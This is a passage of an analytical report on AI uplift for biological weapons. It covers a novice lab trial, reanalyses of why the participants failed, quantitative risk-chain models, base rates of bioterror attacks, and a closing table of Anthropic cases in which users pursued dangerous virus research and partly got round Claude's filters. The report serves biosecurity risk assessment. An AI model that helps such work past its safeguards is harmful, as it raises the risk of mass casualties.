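The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. These measures overlap, since people who finish sooner are more likely to finish at all, but together they make it likely that AI helped with this task.

### What the intervals exclude

Before the trial, the team assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with AI, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. The actual difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. This is good evidence against a gain as large as the team assumed. However, a doubling of the internet group's completion rate, which would be a gain of 6.6 points, falls just inside the interval.

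With so few successes, the trial also had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result if the model doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

A Bayesian statistical model of all five tasks together, which accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's ability, estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Given the model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and there is an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. For completing the three core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

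The figure of 1.42 comes from a post-hoc analysis that the team added because success rates were so low. Researchers who choose a method after seeing the data can unintentionally pick one that gives a more favourable result. Hong and colleagues reduced this worry by trying four versions of the model, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But the estimate averages over different kinds of task, so a warm-up exercise with coloured liquid contributes to a figure that people may cite as evidence about building viruses. A modest benefit on individual tasks is more likely than not, a tripling is unlikely, and no benefit remains possible.

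### Progress short of completion

Since most people failed, Hong and colleagues also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on all but the last step of cloning, or 21 of the 22. Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17, apparently because it divides the work differently.

The 22 steps are not separate experiments, so the AI group's lead at 21 of them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. If AI only leads more people to start a task, the AI group will tend to be ahead at the later steps too, because the same people pass through them. A better analysis counts each person once per task, by the furthest step they reached. On that measure, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is fairly good evidence of some help, but it gives little indication of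 how much.

Partial progress could matter to an attacker with more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues reason that people who reach later steps are more likely to succeed eventually. That is plausible for cell culture, where the AI group kept its lead to the end, but less convincing for cloning, where the lead disappeared at the final step. The AI group asked for its first cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups asked for the correct ones at similar rates.

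### Two smaller studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of a US government laboratory at Los Alamos who had no wet-lab experience. Five used OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Everyone had about three days to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

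Participants who failed could try again. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four out of five eventually succeeded with AI and three out of five without it, but their description of the group without AI adds up to only two successes. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which could have hidden part of any difference between the groups. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, OpenAI provided the models.

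The pilot is more useful for what its staff observed. In an early round of the study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with speech and video. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should concentrate on how AI helps, since they will usually be too small for statistical tests. That is good advice for a study of ten people, but governments and developers also need to know how much AI helps, and observation alone can't measure that.

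Both trials used tasks that made uplift harder to detect. People could often finish the insulin task without AI, at least with some help from staff, which left little room for improvement. In the larger trial, the core sequence was so hard that almost nobody in either group finished it.

Anthropic has also published a small laboratory study. Hong and colleagues describe it, the Los Alamos pilot, and work by the UK AI Security Institute as having at most ten participants, covering only a short period, or both. Such studies can show where people get stuck, but none could confirm or overturn the result of a trial with 153 people.

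### Poor hands or bad advice?

In the first analysis of the large trial, lack of skill looked like the main obstacle to cloning. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 asked for cloning materials and 56 of those asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. That left 44 who seemed to have known what to do but been unable to do it.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked this against notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They found that many participants had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. Going by each person's last attempt, 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination. Another four had chosen the right pieces but the wrong method for joining them. That leaves 29 people, not 56, whose plan could have worked.

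Choosing the pieces meant comparing sequences on a computer and required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues had expected models to do this well if users gave them enough context, but the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Of the 48 people who asked for materials and did not finish, 31 had a plan that could not have succeeded regardless of their manual skill.

Twelve of the 29 people succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the 21% implied by the first analysis. Rodriguez and colleagues reasonably present 41% as an upper figure for success at the bench, since the 29 were not a random sample of the AI group. People who choose the right pieces are probably more careful than average, or better at getting help from a model, and may be better at laboratory work for the same reasons.

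Looking only at last attempts creates a second bias. People who succeeded could stop, so their last recorded plan was a good one by definition. But someone who started with the right plan, failed through lack of skill, and then switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure under the new coding. This bias also makes the 41% figure too high.

If all 31 people with unworkable plans had received and followed correct advice, the total number of successes would have been roughly between 12 and 25. The lower figure assumes that none of the 31 had the necessary bench skill, and the higher figure assumes that they did as well as the other 29. The success rate for the whole AI group would then have been between 16% and 32%, compared with 18% for the internet group.

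Better advice on cloning could also have changed the main result. Fourteen people in the AI group produced the virus, so perfect cloning advice alone could have raised the number who completed all three core tasks from four to at most 14. That maximum would have made the AI group's success rate nearly three times the internet group's, although the true change would probably have been much smaller. The trial's finding of no effect may therefore depend heavily on one computer-based decision.

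The figures of 56, 29 and 12 cover only the AI group. People in the internet group faced the same choice, and 14 of them completed the cloning. Without the same detailed recoding for both groups, it is unclear whether the models caused more planning errors than web searches would have. The new analysis still leaves a role for practical skill, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

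### Why high test scores did not carry over

The sceptics' usual explanation is tacit knowledge, and they cite the history of weapons programmes as evidence. The trial also offers some support, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach sterile technique, or how to recognize healthy cells, better than text does.

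But the results across tasks don't fit a simple version of this explanation. Cell culture was expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI helped most clearly on this task. Cloning involves much more planning at a computer, where models should have had an advantage, but the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group.

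Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that lab inexperience is a poor defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The cell culture results partly support them, but only nine of 153 novices completed all three core tasks, even with the materials supplied. Jia and her colleagues at SecureBio draw on their own laboratory experience rather than a new trial. Mak also worked on the reanalysis, so the paper is not fully independent of it.

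Wrong answers from the models explain much of the cloning results. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice may discover the error only when an experiment fails, and even then may blame their own technique.

Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. Luca Righetti, the other senior author, wrote for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026) that the trial measured the models' abilities together with people's ability to use them. It could therefore understate what a more skilled user would get from the same models.

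Heavier users did not do measurably better at cell culture, which seems to count against this explanation, though the estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter. A substantial increase in use was associated with odds of success from 29% lower to 2.7 times higher. People who are struggling may also ask the AI more questions, which would hide a benefit from using it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

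It is hard to tell whether a bad answer comes from a weak model or a badly written question. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. An expert who writes a benchmark question uses the right terms and includes the necessary context, while a novice often doesn't know what to include. *LABBench2* (2026), a benchmark for biology research, reports a related effect from making an older set of tasks more realistic. Models had to write their own answers and sometimes find information in files, and their accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. Some of that fall may be due to fewer lucky guesses.

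The trial's length is another possible explanation. The median participant took about 31 days to complete cell culture with AI and 45 without it, in a trial that lasted about eight weeks. That left little time for virus production, which participants could attempt only after they had kept cells alive. A longer trial might have let the AI group turn its head start into more completed tasks, or it might have let the internet group catch up.

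No single explanation covers the failures in every task. In cloning, wrong advice and poor questions probably account for a large part of the AI group's failures, though more than half of those with the right plan also failed at the bench. Virus production has not been reanalysed in the same way, and lack of practice and lack of time are at least as plausible there as wrong advice and poor questions.

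### Would newer models help more?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the trial, and suggest that future trials could find more uplift. The improvement in advice is believable, because choosing DNA pieces is the kind of computer task on which models have improved quickly. But its effect on what people can do has not been measured, and a novice would still have to give the model the right information, follow its answer and carry out the work. In the written trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices usually scored well below the models they were using.

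Checking new models only for the mistakes old models made can also make the new ones look better than they are, because it misses other kinds of mistakes. A model that chooses the right DNA pieces may still give bad advice at a later step, one that few participants reached in 2025. The best reason to expect more uplift is that so many participants failed at a decision that newer models apparently get right. Only a new trial can measure how many people would go on to finish after getting that decision right.

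As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still describes the evidence for uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed. Righetti's account for METR helps explain the delay. The 2025 trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies launched four new frontier models during the trial.

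The trial also tested only one threat model, in which a novice does the laboratory work alone. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, points out that a novice might instead use AI to design an experiment and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, and the results of written trials would matter more. But the novice would need a laboratory to accept the order, which would give its staff a chance to notice something wrong. Righetti adds that AI might help teams of experts design new weapons, but that this would be harder to test because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

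## From an average effect to the chance of a catastrophe

Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure only how often volunteers finish a set of tasks. A catastrophe also requires someone who wants to cause one and gets through every other stage, and an attack that does enormous harm. The risk of catastrophe could therefore rise a lot even if the average effect in the laboratory is small, because AI might also help at other stages or greatly help a few dangerous people. The risk could also stay the same, if some other obstacle still stops everyone. To choose between these possibilities, analysts need a model of the whole path from intent to harm.

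### The risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. With the number of people who might try, the chain becomes:

expected catastrophes per year = number of actors × chance that one tries in a given year × chance of success at stage 1 × … × chance of success at the last stage

Analysts can work this out separately for each type of actor, such as novices and trained biologists, then add up the results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula that also multiplies by the harm per successful attack, but it gives no figures for attempts or harm in biology.

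In an invented example, a million people could try to cause a catastrophe, and one in 100,000 of them does try each year. Each attempt has five stages with a 10% chance of success at each, so its overall chance of success is one in 100,000. Ten attempts a year then produce one catastrophe every 10,000 years on average. If AI raises the chance of success at one stage from 10% to 14%, the overall chance rises 1.4-fold, to one catastrophe about every 7,100 years. If AI does the same at all five stages, the overall chance rises about 5.4-fold (1.4 to the fifth power), to one about every 1,900 years. But if one stage remains impossible, the overall chance stays at zero however much AI helps with the other four.

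The example assumes that AI helps equally at every open stage and doesn't change how many people try. It also assumes that each percentage is the chance of success among people who passed the earlier stages, and that AI raises this chance for them too. The last assumption is the easiest to overlook, and the Active Site trial shows why it matters.

### Why gains may not multiply

The trial's estimate for a typical laboratory task was also about 1.4, but its overall result showed no compounding. People with AI were 1.54 times as likely to produce the virus as people without it. But among those who produced it, 29% of the people with AI had also completed cloning, compared with 56% of the people without it. Multiplying 1.54 by the ratio of those percentages, 0.51, gives the overall result of 0.79.

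With so few people, this could easily be chance, but a selection effect would produce the same pattern. If AI gets weaker candidates through one stage, the people who reach the next will be less able on average than the few who would have got there unaided. Luca Righetti allows for this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the most detailed public attempt to put numbers on the chain. He considers a future AI that helps with both laboratory work and the operational side of an attack, but he keeps the operational success rate unchanged because he assumes that the lower ability of the additional people who reach that point roughly cancels out the benefit of the AI's advice.

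People who are skilled at one task also tend to be skilled at others. If success at virus production had been unrelated to success at cloning, only 2% to 3% of each group in the trial would have completed the core tasks, but 5.2% and 6.6% did. Someone who multiplies average success rates from separate tasks may therefore underestimate the absolute risk and overestimate AI's effect on it.

### Bottlenecks and alternative routes

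*Who Should We Fear More* argues that when stages differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do. Suppose four stages each have a 50% chance of success and the fifth has a 1% chance. Doubling the chance at any stage doubles the overall chance of success, but the chance at an easy stage can only double, while the chance at the hard one could rise a hundredfold. Laboratory trials are therefore most informative if laboratory work is the hardest stage. Some sceptics think the hardest stage may instead involve materials, organization or release.

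Some stages have more than one route through them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a stage with several routes fails only if every route fails:

chance of passing the stage = 1 − (1 − chance by route A) × (1 − chance by route B)

If a novice has a 1% chance of doing the work personally and AI opens a second route with a 10% chance, such as having trained staff do it, the overall chance of success rises to 10.9%. The novice's own skill hasn't improved, so a trial of that skill would find no uplift. The same paper suggests that automated laboratories and AI design tools may turn some physical barriers into information problems, which AI can more easily address.

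A multiplier can't describe how AI changes the odds at a stage that nobody currently passes, because any multiple of zero is zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) discusses this problem for unskilled hackers who, with AI, take up a kind of attack that none of them attempted before. Analysts can't apply a percentage increase to zero attacks, so they have to justify an absolute number of new ones. Similarly, a risk ratio from a trial in which some people succeeded without AI can't be applied to a stage that nobody currently passes. AI might make no difference at that stage, or it might give people a small chance of passing it, and even a small chance would matter more than a 1.4-fold gain at another stage.

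### What an average conceals

An average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 51% for one person in 100 and does nothing for anyone else. The average gain is half a percentage point, far too small for any existing trial to detect. A randomly chosen group of 77 people, the size of the AI group in the Active Site trial, would have a 46% chance of including nobody who benefits.

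Despite this variation, half a percentage point is still the right figure for calculating the expected number of additional successes if would-be attackers benefit from AI as often as everyone else. The average understates the danger only if the people who gain most are also more likely to try, or to keep trying.

A determined attacker could spend longer than a volunteer learning to use a model well and practising in the laboratory. But an attacker has to work in secret, and may not be patient. The trial recruited volunteers for a harmless project, so it offers little evidence about the net effect of these differences.

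Righetti tried to estimate persistence from past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, and used data on diets, gym membership and New Year's resolutions as a rough check. He estimates that, of the attackers who put in one month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. If he is right, AI can't raise the overall success rate much by helping only the most persistent people, because there are so few of them. It would also have to help those who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

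Speed therefore matters more than it may seem. Righetti estimates that the share of people still working on a project roughly halves each time its duration doubles. A model that cut a project from a year to six months would roughly double the number who lasted to the end, even if it made no individual step more likely to succeed. The AI group's six-day lead in cell culture is far smaller than a six-month saving, but a count of successes after a fixed period can miss this kind of benefit.

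### Many novices or a few experts?

Whether novices or trained people deserve more attention depends partly on how many steps the task requires, because novices are more numerous but much less likely to succeed. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 novices each have a 10% chance of success at every step, and a single expert team has a 90% chance. With four steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for all the novices combined and 0.66 for the team. With three steps, it is 1 for the novices and 0.73 for the team. An AI model that made one of the four steps trivial for everyone would therefore make the novices the greater danger in this case.

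*Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same conclusion with more realistic assumptions, in which actors become rarer as they become more powerful and their chance of success at each step rises along an S-shaped curve. When an attack takes many steps, a powerful actor is the most likely source, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. Montague (2023) summarizes the paper as arguing that weak actors as a class "represent the bulk of the danger", but this is true in the model only when an attack takes few steps. Montague's own view, which Righetti quotes, is that lone actors lack the resources and that small, ideologically motivated organizations are the most relevant threat.

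*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the risk comes from people and groups with few resources. It says that bioterrorism is rare mainly because of technological limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. The claim about motivation is much harder to support than the one about technology, and the case for worrying about novices depends on both.

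People who worry more about experts argue that experts benefit from a new model first. A trained biologist knows what to ask, can spot wrong answers and may already have a laboratory. By the time a model can guide a beginner through a whole project, it will already have spent some time helping people with partial training past particular obstacles. On this view, developers who wait for a trial to show that a model helps novices will miss the earlier danger. Anthropic's written trials with biologists give the argument some support, but the Active Site trial couldn't test it, because all its participants were novices.

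The usual reply is that experts need the help least. Righetti cites a 2024 assessment by Rose and others that gave highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance of success and novices 5% at most. On those figures, AI could raise experts' chance at most 1.8-fold before it reached 100%, while novices have room for at least a 20-fold increase. But Righetti assumes that only about 20% of biologists with laboratory doctorates could make a virus with the effort they would be willing to put in, which leaves room for a fivefold increase. The danger AI could add through experts therefore depends heavily on how capable they already are, and published estimates of that differ several-fold.

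The reply is also much stronger for known weapons than for novel ones. A specialist may need no help to reproduce an agent described in the scientific literature, but almost nobody can reliably design a more dangerous one. So a developer might reasonably use trials with novices to judge a threshold like CB-1 and trials with experts for one like CB-2.

### Putting numbers on the chain

Righetti's model covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. It multiplies six quantities: the number of people with enough money for equipment, their chance of succeeding in the laboratory, their chance of succeeding on the operational side, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that follow. He compares the present with a future in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering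 graduates to make a known virus and also helps with attack plans. The last row of this table is the product of his central values, and the arrows show the change from the present to that future.

| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
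| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of the total risk | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

(The published version labels the third row as the share of people whom the authorities would still catch or stop, but the calculation uses it as a success rate.)

On these figures, people who worry most about experts are right for now, but less trained actors become the greater risk in the future, because the biologists' risk doubles while the graduates' risk rises 22-fold. The greatest future concern is therefore people with a scientific education but little relevant laboratory practice, rather than complete beginners or specialists.

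The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, about sevenfold. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected a somewhat smaller, fivefold increase from a different set of AI capabilities. The sevenfold increase falls to roughly fourfold without the assumption that easier success would encourage twice as many people without doctorates to try.

Righetti also changed the graduates' figures, first separately and then together. Raising their laboratory success rate from 1% to 10% increased expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to fewer than 10,000. Assuming that one graduate in a million would try, more than 30 times his central estimate, kept expected deaths below 33,000. Making both changes pushed them above 100,000. The result illustrates the argument about bottlenecks, since easing one has a limited effect while another remains.

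The model's 90% ranges for the annual risk are very wide and overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% at present and from 0.15% to about 13% with the more capable AI. Righetti attributes the width of the present range mainly to uncertainty about how many biologists with doctorates would want to do this and how deadly the worst epidemics would be. To estimate the number of biologists, he relied on comparisons such as past attempts to assassinate American presidents, because there are few relevant biological cases.

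The lower figures of 0.1% and 0.6% are the medians from six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model. They had already read a draft containing Righetti's figures, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. They also disagreed with one another, sometimes so much that their ranges for the same input didn't overlap.

The Active Site trial suggests that mid-2025 models fell short of the level that Righetti describes. He assumes a gain of ten percentage points in laboratory success, while the upper end of the trial's 95% confidence interval for completing the core tasks was 6.9 points. The comparison is rough because the trial allowed eight weeks instead of three months and most of its participants were still undergraduates. The trial also can't show whether 2026 models fall short.

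*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) applies the same kind of multiplication to the instructions a language model writes. It estimates each step's chance of success by comparing the text with similar steps, multiplies the chances together, and weights the result by casualty estimates based on past biological weapons. Small errors in the estimate for each step can change the result greatly. If each of fifty steps works 95% of the time, all fifty succeed in about 8% of attempts, compared with 61% if each works 99% of the time. The cumulative version of the score bases the frequency of attacks on the 30 mass murders in 2017. That probably overstates the threat, because few mass murderers would spend months on laboratory work.

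### The weight of the largest epidemics

In his model, Righetti assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. Most of the studies and forecasts he compared imply averages between 1 million and 4.5 million, but the range falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. In a further scenario, AI also helps people identify more dangerous pathogens. The annual chance of an epidemic then rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year because he assumes the epidemics are four times as deadly.

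*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) illustrates the same sensitivity with data on chemical and biological terrorist attacks. In its simplest extrapolation, attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Under that pattern, the average attack would kill about 200 people if no attack could kill more than 10,000, and about 2,000 people if the limit were a million, although small attacks would be equally common in both cases. The paper calls the extrapolation "naive", and attacks with chemicals or non-contagious agents may be a poor guide to epidemics. But if the pattern is even roughly right, a technology that made the largest attacks possible could multiply the expected deaths while barely changing how often attacks succeed.

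## What the absence of attacks tells us

Estimates of the risk are uncertain partly because there have been few biological attacks to learn from. Nobody has publicly documented a mass-casualty biological attack in which AI played a part. Sceptics find this record reassuring, but even if the annual risk were 1.5%, the past few years would probably have passed without such an attack.

### Attacks since 1970

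The number of biological attacks depends on the definition. CTC Sentinel's *Going Viral* reports that the Global Terrorism Database lists 38 among more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019. A 2015 analysis cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* found 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. Only one of them, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. Other estimates also include ordinary crimes with biological agents and range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. Many of the incidents were hoaxes, threats or attacks without casualties.

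*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counted 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, with 19 deaths and 59 injuries. It counted 434 events involving chemical agents, with 965 deaths. The counts come from a University of Maryland database that includes plans and threats. An event involving both kinds of agent counts toward both totals, so chemicals may have caused a few of the 19 deaths.

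The most common biological agent was ricin, a plant toxin, which appeared in 51 of the 123 events. Ricin, anthrax and botulinum toxin together make up about two thirds of the list, and none of them normally spreads from person to person. The record therefore contains few known attempts to deliberately start an epidemic, the kind of attack forecasters fear most.

A single attack can also dominate the totals. In 1984, attackers contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in Oregon with salmonella and injured 751 people, according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a review of emergency planning. That is more than 12 times the number of injuries Tin and colleagues found for 1990 to 2020. A count of deaths leaves out failures such as Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to disperse anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, which Security Today's *Anthrax/Bio-Chem Attacks Rare, Records Show* (2008)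 describes. That attempt is evidence that some groups want a biological weapon, and that wanting one is not enough to carry out a successful attack.

The closest known case to an AI-assisted biological attack is an alleged plot in India that police in Gujarat disrupted in November 2025. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a doctor and two younger accomplices who allegedly tried to produce ricin for a mass poisoning, directed by a handler linked to Islamic State. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, the suspects reportedly asked chatbots and AI search tools about making the toxin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped. Ricin was the most common choice before chatbots existed, so another ricin plot doesn't by itself suggest that AI has changed anything.

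Conventional plots are more common. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in October 2026, reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Would-be attackers evidently use chatbots, but the count doesn't show how many of them needed one. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project or released a pathogen on its own.

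### What quiet years can rule out

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a drug trial finds no cases of a rare side effect. Zero cases among 100 patients doesn't mean zero risk, but it does limit how large the risk could plausibly be. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives a quick estimate of that limit. Applied to attacks, it becomes:

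upper 95% bound on the annual risk ≈ 3 ÷ number of quiet years

If the annual risk is a constant p, the chance of n years in a row without an attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true annual risk were higher than 3/n, the chance of at least one attack by now would have been more than 95%.

Chatbots became widely available at the end of 2022, and the three full years since then, 2023 to 2025, passed without a mass-casualty biological attack. For three years, the rule of three gives a bound of 100%, which excludes nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for samples larger than 30. Solving the equation exactly gives 63%, so the three years rule out only an annual risk above that, and nobody in this dispute has proposed one that high.

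Even a longer record sets only a loose limit on the risk. No biological attack killed more than 100,000 people in the 56 years from 1970 to 2025, which gives an upper bound of about 5% on the annual probability of one. The two medians that Williams and colleagues obtained from experts were 0.3% and 1.5%, so the bound is more than three times the higher one. It would take about 200 years without such an attack to lower the bound to 1.5%, and about 1,000 to lower it to 0.3%.

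Instead of looking for an upper limit, one can ask how well each of several possible risks would have predicted the quiet years:

| Annual risk | Chance of 3 quiet years | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 25 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99.1% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| 1.5% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 68.5% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 34.9% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | almost zero |

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. Three years without an attack have a probability of 99.1% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 95.6% if it is 1.5%, so they favour the lower figure by a ratio of 1.04. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the higher figure a probability of 49.1% instead of 50%. It would take about 190 years without an attack for the ratio to reach 10.

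A single catastrophe would be much more informative than a quiet year. It is five times as likely in any given year if the annual risk is 1.5% rather than 0.3%, so one event would raise the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 83%. It would take about 133 quiet years to cancel that out. People who cite the absence of attacks as support for the lower figure are relying on very weak evidence, which one event could outweigh.

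Years without an attack are strong evidence against the claim that attacks are likely every year. Three such years are about eight times as likely if the annual risk is 0.3% as if it is 50%. Bergen (2026) recounts that after the attacks of September 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney worried so much about chemical or biological terrorism that he travelled with a full biohazard suit. Bergen thinks officials might have been more sceptical had they known the history of such weapons. No mass-casualty biological attack occurred in the 25 years that followed. If someone in 2001 had put the annual chance of one at 10%, their estimate would have implied only a 7% chance of that outcome.

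Some current warnings will also be testable soon. Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, said in 2026 that the coming year could bring either a major hack of a company's systems or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. He gave no probability for the biological incident, so nobody can say how much a year without one would count against his warning. If he meant 90%, it would count against him by about ten to one compared with a forecast near zero, but if he meant 2%, it would count for almost nothing.

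Smaller incidents are frequent enough that we could detect a change in their rate sooner. If the usual rate is one a year and AI tripled it, we would expect about nine incidents in three years, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only 2%. But this works only if someone keeps counting incidents by the same definition. And most small incidents involve toxins or hoaxes, so even a clear increase would show more about intent than about the risk of an epidemic.

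### Changing models, delays and missed attempts

The calculations above use the same risk for every year, but models keep improving. Suppose the annual risk was 0.1% in 2023 and triples each year. The chance of no attack in the first three years is then 98.7%, yet the risk reaches 2.7% in the fourth year and 8.1% in the fifth. Most of the years without an attack came when models were weakest, so they provide little evidence about current models.

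Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The company's tests clearly showed that models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for today's models. If it is right, the period without attacks that is relevant to trained attackers is probably less than a year. For novices it is a little longer, because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help them.

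An attack may also come long after models make it possible. Someone has to learn what a model can do, decide to use it, and then complete the planning, laboratory work and release. If that takes two years, the absence of attacks in 2025 mostly reflects what models could do in 2023. Each further year without an attack makes a short delay less plausible as an explanation, so anyone who relies on this argument should say how long the delay is likely to last.

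Some attempts may have gone unnoticed. *Missing data as data* describes a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. That result is good evidence that burglary is rare if 99% of residents responded, but much weaker evidence if only 10% did. Tin and colleagues acknowledge that their database relies on public sources and may miss events in countries with weak or restricted news media. The database also excludes anything a state does, so a government could run a weapons programme for years without adding to the count.

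Anthropic points out that even a successful attack would be difficult to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak if it used a virus that already circulates. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, thinks investigators are still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next biological attack. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would hardly go unnoticed, even if nobody identified its origin. Missed events are therefore a bigger problem for estimates of how many people attempt attacks than for the count of catastrophes.

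These points all make the absence of attacks weaker evidence of safety, but they are not evidence of danger, because we would expect the same absence if AI gave attackers no help at all.

### Could safeguards explain the quiet?

Safeguards may also have prevented attacks that AI would otherwise have enabled. This is a reasonable hypothesis, since a disease can become rare because people get vaccinated against it. But it can make a warning unfalsifiable, because an attack would be taken to confirm the warning, while the absence of attacks would be taken to show that the safeguards worked. If the warning fits both outcomes equally well, neither is evidence for it.

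Sceptics can make the same mistake. They might take every year without an attack as proof that AI adds no risk, then respond to an attack by saying the attacker could have found everything on the internet. The Indian case shows how easily this could happen, because even when suspects have allegedly consulted chatbots, it is hard to tell whether the answers made a difference.

The record of attacks also can't show whether safeguards work. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the annual risk at 1.25% in one AI scenario, and at 0.4% with safeguards and DNA screening added. At those rates, the chance of three years without an attack is 96.3% in the first case and 98.8% in the second. The absence of attacks therefore doesn't prove a company's claim that its safeguards work or a sceptic's claim that they are unnecessary.

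The hypothesis that safeguards have prevented attacks can be tested if its supporters say what else should be true. Successful safeguards should leave evidence, such as blocked requests from people with harmful aims or projects that stall after a refusal. Safeguards also can't explain the absence of attacks using models that have no effective safeguards. If such models became as capable as the protected ones and remained available for years without an attack, a lack of intent or materials would be a better explanation than safeguards.

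### Five biology cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives some evidence of this kind. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development:

| Research | What Claude contributed | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, with the work planned at a military institute | Later, editing of research documents | Blocked the original requests for help with a grant application |
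| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the user to weaker models |
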